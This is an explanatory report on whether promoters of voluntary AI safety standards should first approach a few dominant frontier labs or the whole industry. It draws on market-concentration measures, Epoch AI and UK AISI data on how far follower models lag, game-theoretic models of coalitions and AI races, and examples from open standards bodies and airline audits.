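# Voluntary AI Standards in a Concentrated Market: A Few Dominant Labs or the Whole Industry

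## What voluntary AI standards are, and how concentrated AI development is

A voluntary AI standard is a safety practice that a company states and adopts without being legally required to, whether or not anyone checks it. A developer might promise to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) against theft. AI companies have signed several sets of such promises since 2023. Other industries have used voluntary standards for much longer. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes how builders across North America follow Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design, whose requirements range from water use to bicycle parking. Binding rules tend to take longer to develop. Speakers at the workshops behind that paper said that the US workplace-safety agency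 can take 10 to 12 years to write one.

The people who promote a standard have limited time and influence, so they must decide whether to first approach the three to six labs that build the most capable models or the whole industry. The most capable models at a given time make up the *frontier*, and the few developers that together hold most frontier capability are the *dominant labs*. A *targeted scheme* is a standard negotiated with the dominant labs, which adopt it first; a *broad scheme* seeks members large and small. A targeted scheme needs fewer signatures, but a firm outside it can become a *free rider*, which benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself, and the restricted work may move to such firms (*leakage*). A broad scheme leaves fewer firms outside but has to satisfy many more parties. The choice therefore depends largely on how much of the dangerous work the dominant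 labs do, and estimates of that share depend heavily on what one counts.

The question comes from a project that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, began in 2023. He asked for short case studies of standards in other industries and offered to pay for them, by default for up to 50 hours at $75 an hour or more. People interested in AI standards disagreed about how to proceed, and he thought the history of widely adopted standards could spare them some trial and error. He particularly wanted voluntary standards that later shaped regulation, standards that require an assessor's judgement rather than a checklist, and failures as well as successes. One failure he had in mind was bond credit ratings. Cautious institutions relied on these ratings and turned out to have taken on too much risk.

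In 2024 he published a list of about forty studies, including ones on the Basel Accords on bank capital, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the Forest Stewardship Council and doping controls in boxing. He had meant to write up his reflections but published only the links, so he gave no conclusion about whom to approach first. The studies' lessons may not carry over to AI, because many industries broadly agree on what counts as safe, while AI experts do not yet agree on how to show that a very capable model is safe.

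### Signing, adopting, complying and being verified

News reports often treat signing, adopting, complying with and verifying a standard as one event. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. It *signs* when an executive puts the company's name to the promise. It *adopts* the standard when it writes the test into its release procedure and gives somebody the staff and authority to hold a release back. It *complies* if it runs the test on every model it releases, including any that are behind schedule. Its compliance is *verified* when someone else establishes that it ran the tests. Standards bodies call this last step conformity assessment, which Narayanan and colleagues describe as a demonstration, through testing, inspection, auditing or certification, that a product or firm meets the stated requirements.

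A company can sign a standard without changing what it does. Another can run the tests for years without signing, perhaps because its lawyers dislike public promises, and a third can comply fully but have no way to prove it. Some promises are *conditional commitments*, which a company may relax if its rivals do not follow the same practice. A developer that drops a test under such a clause has still complied, though the danger to the public is the same as if it had broken its promise.

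Promoters of a standard ultimately want *coverage*, the share of the risky activity carried out by firms that follow the standard. Coverage depends on compliance, so a list of signatories can overstate it if some firms sign but don't comply, or understate it if others comply without signing. Measuring coverage also requires deciding which activity is risky and determining how much of it each firm does, which is where measures of concentration are useful.

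### Two measures of concentration

Take an invented industry of seven firms with market shares of 30, 25, 20, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the largest firms: the top three hold 75 percent. The other common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms:

30² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² + 5² + 5² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 2,100

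The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and is near zero when the market is split among many tiny firms. Squaring the market shares makes large firms count for more than their share. In the example, the four smallest firms hold a quarter of the market but contribute only 175 of the 2,100 points.

Two industries can have the same top-three share but very different HHIs, and the difference matters to someone planning a negotiation. If the shares were instead 65 percent for one firm and 5 percent for each of seven others, the top three would still hold 75 percent, but the HHI would more than double, to 4,400. In the first industry, a promoter has to win over three firms of similar size, each watching the other two. In the second, the promoter has to persuade the largest firm, because all the others together would cover only 35 percent of the market.

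The US merger guidelines are the usual yardstick for concentration. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classes a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The invented industry is above that threshold, as is any market of five equal firms (2,000), while a market of six equal firms (1,667) is below it. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed harm from a merger only where the index exceeded 2,500, and the 2023 edition lowered that threshold to 1,800, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The 2023 guidelines remain in use, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats them as the agencies' guidance in a review of the third quarter of 2026.

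Regulators chose the 1,800 threshold to flag mergers that might harm competition, not to mark the point at which a safety agreement among a few firms becomes workable. Counting the significant competitors is more useful for AI. The Department of Justice recommends this alternative in an endnote for cases where shares are hard to measure or where a clear gap separates the significant firms from the rest.

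### Four markets, four answers

"The AI market" could mean revenue, users, computing power or frontier capability, and the top firms differ from one to the next.

The most reliable 2026 revenue figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it filed to sell shares to the public. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes CNBC's report that the amended filing shows revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including roughly $17 billion in the third quarter, a pace of about $68 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was slightly more than the $16.3 billion that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports for the whole first half. Calculating Anthropic's market share would require comparable figures for OpenAI and for the model businesses inside Google and Meta, which earn most of their money in other ways. At this rate of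 growth, any estimate of that share would also be out of date within a quarter or two.

Users are even harder to divide among companies, because one person may use several services and companies can count users by the week or by the month. Some models are also *open-weight*, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, modify and run them on a private machine, where nobody counts users. User shares therefore cover, at best, only hosted services, and no 2026 figure is reliable enough to use in an HHI.

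The data on computing power are much better, but they support two different answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Those shares put the HHI at roughly 1,150 or more, however the rest is split among the other four. But OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list because, Epoch AI finds, they rent almost all their chips from cloud companies.

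The ranking changes and the market looks much less concentrated when measured by who *uses* the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. The frontier labs inside Google and Meta may have used another 15 percent. Together, the five probably used less than half. If each had 10 percent, they would contribute only 500 points to the HHI. Much of the rest goes to uses largely unrelated to frontier models, such as social media recommendation systems, and some goes to smaller developers.

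These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI labels them more tentative than its usual work. The main difficulty is that Google splits its chips between its own lab, other internal uses and outside customers, as Epoch AI explains elsewhere. The shares may also change quickly. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two leading users start with a combined 20 percent and that their supply grows a third faster than the world's. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

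The last measure of concentration is capability. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table lists the best-scoring model from each of seven leading developers, based on Epoch AI's data from late May 2026.

| Developer | Model | Release (2026) | ECI score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.35 | 155.79–167.47 |
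| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 156.63 | 154.43–164.92 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 156.18 | 153.09–164.09 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 155.11 | 151.48–163.68 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | April | 150.16 | 147.01–159.05 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April | 149.94 | 147.55–157.07 |

An HHI requires market shares, and these are scores, so it makes more sense to count competitors. The count depends on the cutoff. Four of these developers, all American, score within five points of the top, and all seven, including three Chinese developers, score within ten. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the leading four means little. The ranking also covers only models released at the time, so it leaves out any stronger system that a lab has not released.

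Frontier capability is the right measure for a standard meant to prevent the gravest harms. The risk comes from building and releasing models that can do dangerous things, and a weak model doesn't become dangerous because it has many customers or earns a lot of revenue. A developer with a frontier model should be included even if it has only 2 percent of the industry's revenue, while a company that earns billions from modest chatbots could arguably wait. Revenue does help show which firms can afford to refuse, user numbers are the better denominator for everyday harms such as bad medical advice, and chip ownership shows who could cut off a developer's supply. But none of these three is a good proxy for coverage of frontier risk. The five largest chip owners, for example, include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so a promoter who relied on that list would start with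 the wrong companies.

### How far behind the followers are

Even the capability ranking is incomplete, because a model's danger does not depend on its rank. A model that can help an amateur break into a hospital's network can still do so after it falls to fifth place. If a second developer reaches the same level six months later, its model poses the same danger, and that developer may not belong to any scheme. Promoters therefore also need to know the *follower lag*, the time a less advanced developer takes to match an earlier frontier capability.

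The broadest measurement compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer's own service. In an entry by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson dated 29 May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January. To calculate the lag for each day, the researchers took the best open model then available and counted back to the most recent day on which the leading model was not significantly better. Over the same period, open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

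"Not significantly better" is a generous test. The researchers recomputed the scores many times on resampled test results, and an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of those runs. When they required its score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6 shows why the two tests give different results. It was released in April 2026 with 151.60 points, above GPT-5's 150.00 but below the 153.45 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached in November 2025. By score alone, it was at least five months behind at release.

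Both figures probably understate the true gap, for two reasons that Epoch AI gives. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading closed labs do not always release their best models. Epoch AI also reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. A promoter wants to know how far followers trail leaders, but these figures compare open models with closed ones, so they do not show how far a second-tier developer's closed model trails.

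In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag in this one dangerous field at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

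AISI regards the network result as the weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations, and those lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and its results do not predict whether or when open models will make similar jumps. AISI warns against extending the finding to other capabilities, so the months-long lag in hacking ability does not show how soon followers could match a frontier model's knowledge in a field such as virology.

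The two organisations disagree about whether the followers are catching up. AISI measured a gap in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025, and the 2026 evidence shows a smaller one. Epoch AI found an average lag in general capability of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and its newer estimate is one month longer. Different tests and models could explain the disagreement. Epoch AI's one-month increase is also smaller than the two-month difference made by its choice of test, so it is not yet clear whether the lag in general capability is shrinking. The trend matters a great deal to how long a scheme confined to the dominant labs can keep its coverage.

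## When firms gain from changing together

A firm deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme compares what it would earn inside with what it would earn outside, and both amounts usually depend on how many others have joined. Economists worked out much of the theory with hockey players, whalers and polluting factories in mind, long before anyone proposed safety standards for AI. Whether the theory favours covering a few dominant labs or the whole industry depends largely on the kind of standard and on how unequal the firms are.

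### Three reasons to join

Some standards, such as those for charging plugs and file formats, are useful mainly because others use them. Each firm gains more from such a *compatibility standard* as others join. The economists Heal and Kunreuther describe such choices as reinforcing one another and show that a group stuck in a bad outcome can sometimes tip into one that everyone prefers.

Suppose there are twenty firms (the numbers in the worked examples here are invented). Joining costs 5, and each member brings a gain of 1 to every member, itself included. Outsiders get nothing. A firm that would be the third member loses 2 by joining, so no firm wants to join early. The fifth member breaks even and the sixth gains 1. Each further member makes joining more attractive to the next. A promoter who can bring in five firms therefore gets the other fifteen without further effort.

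Firms may also join to protect a shared reputation. An accident at one firm can hurt the others, because customers and legislators may blame the whole industry. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) model risks that depend on other people's precautions as well as one's own, and find that everyone may invest too little in protection.

Suppose an industry has seven firms. Each has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident if it is careless and no chance if it is careful. Care costs 7. One accident anywhere costs every firm 100, and further accidents add nothing because the industry's reputation is already ruined. If the other six firms are careful, a firm's own care removes a 10 percent chance of losing 100. That is worth 10, so the firm pays for it. If the other six are careless, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of them will ruin the industry's reputation anyway,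 so the firm's own care is worth only 5.3, less than it costs. Once three firms are careful, care is worth 7.3 to a fourth, and the rest follow. Heal and Kunreuther call the smallest group that can set off such a change the *minimum critical coalition*, which in this example has three members.

The tipping depends on the assumption that the first accident does all the damage. If every accident did separate damage, care would be worth 10 to a firm whatever the others did, so each firm could decide on its own.

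*Costly restraint* is harder to organise. Every firm gains if all of them hold back, but each saves money by staying out. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with the aftermath of an injury in which a hockey stick pierced a Boston player's brain. Players told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but that they did so because the others did. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and one said that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody thought, but Schelling reports that he still played without it.

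A single promise by AI labs can involve all these motives. Suppose several labs agree to run the same test for dangerous biological knowledge before each release. Each lab's results become more useful to customers as more labs publish comparable ones, and preventing an accident at one lab protects the others' reputations. But a lab whose model fails the test has to delay its release while rivals sell theirs. Anyone promoting the agreement should worry most about this delay, because labs will be tempted to skip it with every new model, while compatibility and shared reputation may need encouragement only at the start.

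### Twenty equal firms

In a variant of the twenty-firm example, joining still costs 5, but each member now brings a gain of 1 to every firm, whether or not that firm has joined. With this change, the example describes costly restraint rather than a compatibility standard.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
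| 6 | 1 | 6 | 90 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 150 |
| 20 | 15 | – | 300 |

If all twenty firms join, each earns 15. Yet outsiders earn more than members in every row that has both. A member that leaves saves the cost of 5 and loses only the 1 that its own membership brought it, so it gains 4, whether the scheme has six members or twenty. If nothing else changes, the firms will leave one after another until each earns zero again.

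Schelling calls this a multi-person prisoner's dilemma. Everyone has a choice that is best for them whatever the others do, but wants the others to make the opposite choice. He adds a condition that matters for choosing between a targeted and a broad scheme. Some group of participants must do better by restraining themselves together than they would if nobody did, even though free riders do better still. The smallest such group is the minimum viable group, and Schelling calls its size *k*. In the example, *k* is six because five members only break even.

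The minimum viable group is different from the group that tips a compatibility standard, although the two are almost the same size in these examples, at six firms and five. Once five firms have adopted a compatibility standard, the sixth profits by joining and the other fourteen quickly follow. When the agreement requires costly restraint, a sixth member makes the scheme worthwhile for those inside, but the other fourteen still have good reason to stay out.

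A *member-only benefit* is a gain that a firm gets only by joining, such as cheaper insurance. In the example, a benefit of 4 would make a firm indifferent between joining and staying out, and a larger one would bring in all twenty firms. The example doesn't specify who would pay for it. Giving all twenty firms a benefit of 4 would cost 80, which is worthwhile for an industry that gains 300 but hard to fund for a promoter with no money.

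Schelling also doubts that the number of members is always the right measure. If whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to keep each one's share of the cost small. If they want to preserve the stock of whales, the number of vessels outside the agreement probably matters more, because if enough whalers hunt without restraint, those who hold back won't benefit, however many they are. AI standards involve both problems. A shared collection of safety tests is like the lighthouse, and three rich labs could pay for it. Withholding a dangerous capability is more like preserving the whales, since a single developer outside the scheme can release it. In that case, restraint by the dominant labs delays the release by roughly as long as the followers take to catch up.

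Two simplifications make cooperation easier in the example than in reality. A firm in the example always saves 4 by leaving, whereas in Schelling's diagrams the gain from leaving can grow as more participants join. It may well grow among AI developers, because a lab whose rivals were all holding back would have the market for a new capability to itself. Firms in the example can also see what the others are doing. Schelling makes the same assumption for most of his paper but admits that it is often an especially easy case. He points out that some choices are invisible, and that even someone who wants to reveal such a choice cannot do so.

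Checking that members comply costs money. In *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) criticize theorists for never rigorously addressing the obvious point that voluntary policies also need enforcement. In the example, a checking cost of 1 per member would raise the minimum viable group from six firms to seven.

### Seven unequal firms

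AI developers differ greatly in size, and this changes the result. In the seven-firm industry used to illustrate the HHI, the firms have market shares of 30, 25, 20, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent. Suppose that full adoption of a safety standard is worth 100 to the industry and that the firms split this gain by market share. Each firm that adopts contributes its share of the 100, at a cost to itself of 15 times its share. If the largest firm adopts, for example, the industry gains 30 and the firm keeps 30 percent of that, or 9. Its cost is 15 × 0.30 = 4.5.

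| Firm's share | Its gain from adopting alone | Its cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 4.5 | +4.5 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 3.75 | +2.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5% (each of three) | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

The three largest firms adopt the standard on their own, and the other four don't. The dividing line is a market share of 15 percent. A larger firm does more of the risky work and also suffers more of the harm, so its gain from adopting rises with the square of its market share, while its cost rises only in proportion to that share. The largest firm's gain of 9 equals its 900-point contribution to the HHI divided by 100.

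The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that a group member with a large enough stake may supply a shared good by itself, even though everyone else enjoys it for free. Schelling's minimum viable group leads to the same conclusion, because he counts a participant who gives and receives twice as much as the others as a coalition of two. Suppose each 5 percent of the market is one unit. A unit gives up 0.75 to take part and receives 0.25 for every unit taking part, so the minimum viable group is four units. The 20 percent firm has four units and is a viable group on its own, while the 10 percent firm is two units short.

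With three adopters, coverage is 75 percent. The 10 percent firm receives 7.5 without joining and would net only 7 if it joined. After costs, the industry gains 63.75 out of a possible 85. A member-only benefit slightly above 0.5 would bring in each of the four small firms. These benefits would total about 2 and raise the industry's gain by 21.25. On these numbers, a promoter should spend everything on the small firms and nothing on the large ones, contrary to what advocates of a targeted scheme have in mind.

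The example's numbers rest on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The first is that danger is proportional to market share. A small firm's model can be as dangerous as the largest firm's, so covering 75 percent of the market could provide much less than 75 percent of the safety. The second is that only the industry's gains count. No firm takes harm to bystanders into account unless a court, a customer or a government makes it do so. Even a large firm has little reason to adopt the standard if it bears little of the harm it causes.

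### The cost of losing a lead

So far, a firm's cost of adopting the standard has been the same whether or not its rivals adopt it. In a race, a firm that slows down alone also loses ground. If this costs the largest firm another 5, its total cost rises to 9.5, which is more than its gain of 9. The firm then refuses to adopt alone, so it no longer acts as Olson's large member, which supplies the shared good by itself.

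If the three largest firms adopt together, the rivals most likely to overtake the largest firm also slow down, so we assume that its cost of losing ground falls to 1. It receives 30 percent of 75, or 22.5, and pays 4.5 to adopt and 1 for lost ground, leaving 17. If it stayed out while the other two adopted, it would receive 30 percent of 45, or 13.5, and pay nothing. Joining is therefore better by 3.5. The largest firm stays in only while pulling ahead of its slower rivals is worth less than 3.5.

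This is probably the best theoretical case for negotiating with the dominant labs as a group. None of them has to move first, and the group can be small because only close rivals threaten a firm's lead. But the incentive to stay in is weak, and the market leader may not be the firm most likely to leave. Even if the other two lose no ground by slowing down, the 25 percent firm gains only 2.5 by staying in, and the 20 percent firm only 1. If pulling ahead were worth 2 to each of them, the largest firm would stay and the smallest of the three would leave.

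Conditional commitments could make leaving less tempting. If the other two firms would drop the standard as soon as the largest did, the largest would also lose the 13.5 by leaving, so it would stay unless pulling ahead was worth more than 17. But one departure would then end the whole scheme. The largest firm also has to believe the threat, and in the example the other two would still gain by keeping to the standard after it left, unless they too were falling far enough behind to make quitting worthwhile.

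### When a group holds together

By economists' standard test, a group like this will last if no member wants to leave while the others stay, no outsider wants to join, and every member does at least as well as it would with no agreement. Claude d'Aspremont and his co-authors developed the test in 1983 to study price cartels, whose members face much the same temptation to leave. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied the problem for treaties between countries, which no third party can enforce.

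No group drawn from the twenty equal firms passes, because a member always gains 4 by leaving. Among the seven unequal firms, the three largest pass as long as no firm has a lead to lose. Each of the three would be worse off outside, and each of the four small firms would lose 0.5 by joining. A stable group can therefore have permanent free riders, and their presence doesn't mean the group is about to collapse.

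Olson also conjectured that only a small number of participants could sustain full cooperation. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) offers a formal proof, but the limit depends on the problem and ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200. The largest groups can sustain full cooperation only when they gain comparatively little from it. So if a promoter easily wins over a whole industry, the standard may not require much of anyone.

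Firms' incentives change when the failure of a voluntary scheme would leave them worse off than they are now. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, imagine a regulator that limits an industry's total pollution and threatens to tax every firm if the industry does not meet the limit voluntarily. In their simplest example, two identical factories emit 10 units each and the regulator wants a total of 16. Under the tax, each factory would make a profit of $64. If both voluntarily cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other keeps emitting 10 and earns $100.

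Exactly one factory takes part. With its neighbour staying out, it earns $84 by taking part, compared with $64 under the tax. The neighbour stays out because joining would reduce its earnings from $100 to $96. When Dawson and Segerson tighten the limit to 12 units, the lone participant earns only $36, the same as under the tax, so doing nothing becomes another stable outcome. A stricter standard can thus remove a firm's reason to take part when the others don't.

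With many identical firms, they find that the only stable group that meets the limit is the smallest one for which taking part is profitable. Suppose that, in the example of twenty equal firms, members abandon a scheme once it is no longer profitable. If one of six members leaves, the remaining five only break even and give up, so the leaver goes from earning 1 to earning 0. Each of the six therefore has a reason to stay. But if one of twenty members leaves, the other nineteen still earn 14 each and carry on. Each member knows this, so a threat to disband would not keep it in.

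In Dawson and Segerson's model, the industry still meets the limit despite free riding, but at a higher cost, because a few firms make deep cuts that would have cost less if all firms had shared them. They also quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey, which found that agreements made through trade associations tend to have a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized firms. The agency thought this might do little harm to an agreement's results and was more worried about the agreement's stability. For AI, the results would also be a concern if a small firm outside the agreement could build something dangerous.

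Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, add competition for customers. A few identical firms sell the same product, and those that sign an agreement cut their costs, perhaps by sharing techniques or avoiding a tax. If outsiders get the full benefit too, no firm signs unless the regulator sets an industry-wide target of the kind that Dawson and Segerson study. If members keep part of the benefit for themselves, then once membership passes a threshold, they have lower costs and earn more than outsiders, so every remaining firm wants to join. A member-only benefit therefore makes costly restraint more like a compatibility standard, and the promoter only has to recruit enough firms to pass the threshold.

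Brau and Carraro recommend a *minimum participation clause*, under which the agreement takes effect only when a certain number of firms have signed. They cite a count of 122 multilateral environmental agreements in which all but two had such a clause, but they knew of no equivalent in agreements between firms. The idea would suit AI developers who fear moving first, since a lab that signed would not have to slow down until its main rivals had signed too.

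Governments can supply the member-only benefit, as Britain did when it cut an energy levy by 80 percent for firms in its climate agreements. But the benefit gives members a reason to keep others out, because a cost advantage wins customers only while some competitor lacks it. Brau and Carraro find that members may therefore prefer a group smaller than the whole industry, and they want regulators to insist on open membership. If an AI standard starts with the dominant labs and is meant to add everyone else later, the founders could object to the expansion. Brau and Carraro also find that members left to choose their own effort may do too little, and that a compulsory minimum can, within limits, raise even the members' profits.

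Both papers assume identical firms. They can explain why some firms free-ride, but not whether the large or the small ones will.

### Models of AI races

A few researchers have modelled AI developers directly. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) simulates 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories or university departments. Each researcher either gives something up to follow an ethical norm or ignores the norm. If too few in a group follow it, everyone in that group risks losing part of what they have. Researchers then compare themselves with others chosen at random and tend to copy those who are doing better.

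Following the norm benefits a person only if their choice is likely enough to decide whether the group succeeds. One person's choice always decides the outcome when they work alone but almost never does in a huge group, where people do better by ignoring the norm and avoiding the sacrifice it requires. LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation does best in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and people believe that failure would be both likely and serious. They also warn against combining many proposals in one document, since people must then accept all of them to sign.

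This supports negotiating with a handful of labs less than it seems to. Cooperation spreads in the simulation because there are many small groups and people can copy the successful ones. The AI frontier has one small group, with hardly anyone else at the same level to copy it. The simulated researchers are also identical and always cooperate when they choose to, so the simulation leaves out differences in developers' size and the possibility that a lab signs a standard but doesn't comply.

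*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models something closer to a race. Pairs of developers compete to finish a fixed number of steps first, and each is either always safe or always reckless. Being safe lowers a developer's payoff slightly in every round and slows its progress. The winner gets a large prize, but a reckless winner may lose everything in a disaster.

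In one of their settings, the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and a reckless one is 1.5 times as fast. Ignoring the small sums exchanged along the way, two safe developers earn 50 each per round. Two reckless ones would earn 75 each if no disaster happened, so once the chance of disaster exceeds one third, both would do better if both were safe. But a reckless developer who faces a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round before the risk of disaster, and leaves the safe one with almost nothing. If an opponent is equally likely to be safe or reckless, a safe developer earns more on average only when the chance of disaster exceeds 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, recklessness tends to spread even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

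Cimpeanu and colleagues then vary who competes with whom. Recklessness spreads in much the same way whether each developer races all the others or only the same few neighbours. It is much less common in networks where a few developers, called hubs, have many connections and most have few, although the dilemma remains. Making the hubs permanently safe reduces recklessness further, with most of the improvement coming from the first few. In a very long race, one permanently safe developer in a population of about a thousand is usually enough to make everyone safe, but it can also stifle fast development that was worth the risk.

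This result is weak evidence for starting with the dominant labs, because the simulated hubs have more connections than other developers but are no more capable. They are influential because they compete in many races at once and their combined winnings attract imitators. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the benefit of having hubs almost vanished. The simulated populations also contain at least 100 developers, whereas the frontier has fewer than ten.

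The simulations' least realistic assumption is that some developers stay safe however far behind they fall. The largest of the seven invented firms, by contrast, refused to adopt the standard alone because it would fall too far behind. The simulations suggest that others may follow a few influential developers that have committed to safety, but they don't show how someone promoting a standard could get that commitment from a lab that risks losing its lead.

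## The case for broad industry buy-in

People who favour a broad scheme start from the idea that firms may all gain by changing together even when each would lose by changing alone, and even if none of them is public-spirited. Membership has to be wide because firms don't all fear the same competitor. Suppose a mid-sized developer is deciding whether to spend two months testing a model before selling it. If its customers are more likely to switch to another mid-sized developer than to the market leader, a promise by the three dominant labs gives it little protection. But if its closest competitors have to run the same tests, none of them loses customers because of the delay. A firm that trusts everyone else to test can still gain by skipping the tests itself, so a broad scheme also needs member-only benefits or a way to catch cheats.

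A broad scheme also leaves fewer firms to take on work that members restrict. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that three labs do 75 units of some risky work and everyone else does 25. The three agree to stop 60 units, but their customers take 40 of those to firms outside the scheme. The total falls by only 20 units, and coverage drops from 75 percent to 19 percent because members now do 15 of the remaining 80. If the other firms had joined too, those customers would have had no one else to do the work.

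Finally, the firms that must follow a rule have information that the people writing it need. A company that sells diagnostic software knows how hospitals misuse it, and a small developer knows which tests it can't afford. Firms that help write a rule may also follow it more willingly.

If all this is right, a promoter should approach the whole industry at once. The argument's doubtful assumption is that a large group will agree to a standard strict enough to matter and then keep to it.

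### Open consensus standards for AI

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that AI standards should come from organisations open to companies of all sizes, academics and civil society groups. The earliest coordinated effort of this kind is a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, in which national standards organisations represent their countries. It has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management and terminology. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety practices for the most advanced models, is a small alliance of leading labs.

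Open bodies usually decide by consensus, which ISO and the IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. It doesn't have to be unanimous. Under this rule, the dominant labs together could probably block a standard, though one small firm probably couldn't. Mueller and Yoo suggest that AI standards bodies might require consensus within each group of participants rather than across all of them.

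Mueller and Yoo argue for openness mainly because knowledge of AI is scattered. Developers have seen how their systems fail and can test whether a remedy works in practice. Government agencies struggle to hire the same people because private salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000. The relevant knowledge also varies by use: a self-driving car needs different tests from a diagnostic tool, and the people who build each are best placed to judge whether a general standard suits their product. Small companies often lack specialists who could work out good practice, so a concrete standard helps them most. Mueller and Yoo also expect firms that contributed to a standard to do more than comply superficially.

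Some of Mueller and Yoo's evidence comes from technologies in which firms had a commercial reason to agree. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it had better range and speed, and a laptop maker that ignored it would have sold fewer laptops. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee and other early browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded a separate body for web standards, which was very successful. An AI developer, by contrast, may sell its model sooner if it skips a safety test. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some AI standards make products work together but others, such as those against algorithmic bias, impose costs without an immediate return.

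Proponents of voluntary standards expect three pressures to make firms adopt even the costly ones. Governments may regulate if voluntary efforts look inadequate, the public may turn on companies that choose a weak standard over a stronger one, and courts may treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence, though not proof, that a developer took reasonable care. Only the legal benefit clearly favours firms that comply. If participating firms persuade a government not to regulate, firms that don't take part escape regulation too.

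Mueller and Yoo also mainly compare private standards with government regulation. They give good reasons to consult widely, but do not show that a scheme open to everyone gets better results than one that starts with a few labs. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies have each tried to bring their whole industry under one voluntary scheme, with very different results.

### One audit in place of many

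Many airlines sell seats on one another's flights under their own flight numbers, an arrangement called code-sharing. Airlines didn't want to be associated with a partner's crash, so in the 1990s they usually inspected a partner's safety practices before code-sharing with it. The partner's other code-share airlines inspected it too, using different checklists, and regulators ran their own inspections. In 2001 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the main trade association for airlines, set out to create a single audit whose results everyone could use.

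The common audit was partly a compatibility standard, because it could spare each airline more inspections as more airlines joined. If twenty airlines all share flights with one another and each audits every partner, they carry out 380 audits, and each airline hosts 19 teams of inspectors. If they all accept a common audit, 20 audits are enough and each airline hosts one team. With only three airlines, each would have hosted just one fewer team under the common audit.

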